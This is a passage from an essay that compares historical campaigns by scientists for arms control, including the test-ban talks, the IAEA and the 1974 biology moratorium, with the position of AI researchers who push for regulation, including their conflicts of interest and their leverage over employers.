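The best evidence that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists help is the Pugwash scientists' work on sealed seismographs and missile defence. But the scientists' agreement at the UN in 1946 did not end the deadlock over international control, and the seismologists of 1959 divided by nationality. Contact can also endanger the scientists involved, as Bohr found when Kapitza wrote to him.

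Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, summarised by Hatz, helps explain the difference. The more complex a technology is, the more closely the two sides must work together to share it, and the more each risks revealing. Delegations can share a simple idea such as the sealed seismograph in an afternoon, but sharing methods for testing frontier AI may require much more trust.

The test-ban talks give only weak support to the idea that researchers should lead, because most of the scientists' technical work went into tests that the treaty left out. Fujimoto and Benz have a better argument, which is that verification tools are lacking and diplomats cannot invent them by themselves. They also accept that it may be too early for limits on military AI. Meanwhile, governments could use confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstandings by sharing information and do not limit any weapon.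 The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents is close to such a measure.

### Accept partial measures

Baker and Belfield both recommend starting small. The best evidence for this is the IAEA, whose inspectors gained powers after the failure in Iraq.

Other partial measures expanded slowly or not at all. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests came 33 years after the partial ban. The secrecy rules that the scientists' federation accepted in 1946 outlasted its campaign.

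The IAEA had a staff, a budget and a board that could ask governments for more. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention created nothing comparable. Scientists deciding whether to support a weak agreement should therefore check whether it creates a body with paid staff to improve it. The Paris Call on AI creates no such body.

### What if governments' interests decide?

The most serious objection to this advice is that scientists' tactics hardly matter, and Zaidi and Dafoe's own verdict on 1946 suggests the same. The table omits what the people in control would have had to give up, which might explain more than any of the factors it includes. Nixon gave up weapons that his officers doubted they could use, and molecular biologists gave up a few experiments for seven months. Truman would have had to give up a weapon he badly wanted, and scientists did not persuade a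 government to do that in any of the eleven cases.

Still, governments do not always know their own interests. Meselson changed officials' view of germ weapons, and American physicists changed their Soviet colleagues' view of missile defence. Ovchinnikov used the same kind of influence to promote germ weapons. Scientists seem to matter most when officials are undecided or have not understood what a weapon would do for them.

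The atomic scientists foresaw the main problems and had some notable successes, but Ord does not think they obviously did good on balance, partly because their technical work helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner.

It is also hard to draw general lessons from a single case, so Zaidi and Dafoe look for evidence in the many decisions that led to the failure of 1946. This helps, although they know much more about the American decisions than the Soviet ones. Adding cases from biology and AI helps less than it seems to, because the later campaigners had studied the earlier ones and so the cases aren't independent. The famous cases may not be typical either, since the table would omit any success in which scientists quietly dropped a dangerous line of research.

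### Whom the advocates work for

Even sound lessons from the 1940s may not apply to AI researchers, whose position is different. Most of the atomic scientists had worked for one government. They had no financial stake in the bomb and could return to universities after the war, though the government could still punish them by taking away clearances and passports. Many AI researchers work for competing companies, and many own shares in their employer. They stand to gain if it grows quickly, and perhaps also if new rules are too expensive for smaller rivals. When they ask for regulation, an outsider cannot easily tell whether their motive is public safety or financial gain.

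The biologists of 1974 were more easily believed because they postponed their own experiments. An AI researcher who gives up a well-paid job to speak freely makes a similar sacrifice. University scientists such as Bengio do not face the same conflict of interest, but they have less access to the newest models.

AI companies still need their researchers, which gives those researchers an advantage that the Manhattan Project's scientists had lost by the time they campaigned in public. According to Ord, scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the project's cost, but good scientists were the one resource that money could not quickly increase. Once the bomb existed, they had little left to withhold. Belfield believes that AI researchers' opposition to lethal autonomous weapons has already slowed American work on them, but the evidence cited is a survey of researchers' opinions, which cannot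 show that. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have nevertheless formed partnerships with leading AI companies.

Competition between companies also weakens the threat to leave. A physicist who left Los Alamos had no rival American bomb project to join, but an AI researcher who resigns can be working for a competitor within weeks. A campaigner who won over the American government in 1945 had won over the only owner of the bomb, whereas an employee who persuades one AI company to slow down still has to worry about the others, unless a government makes them all slow down.
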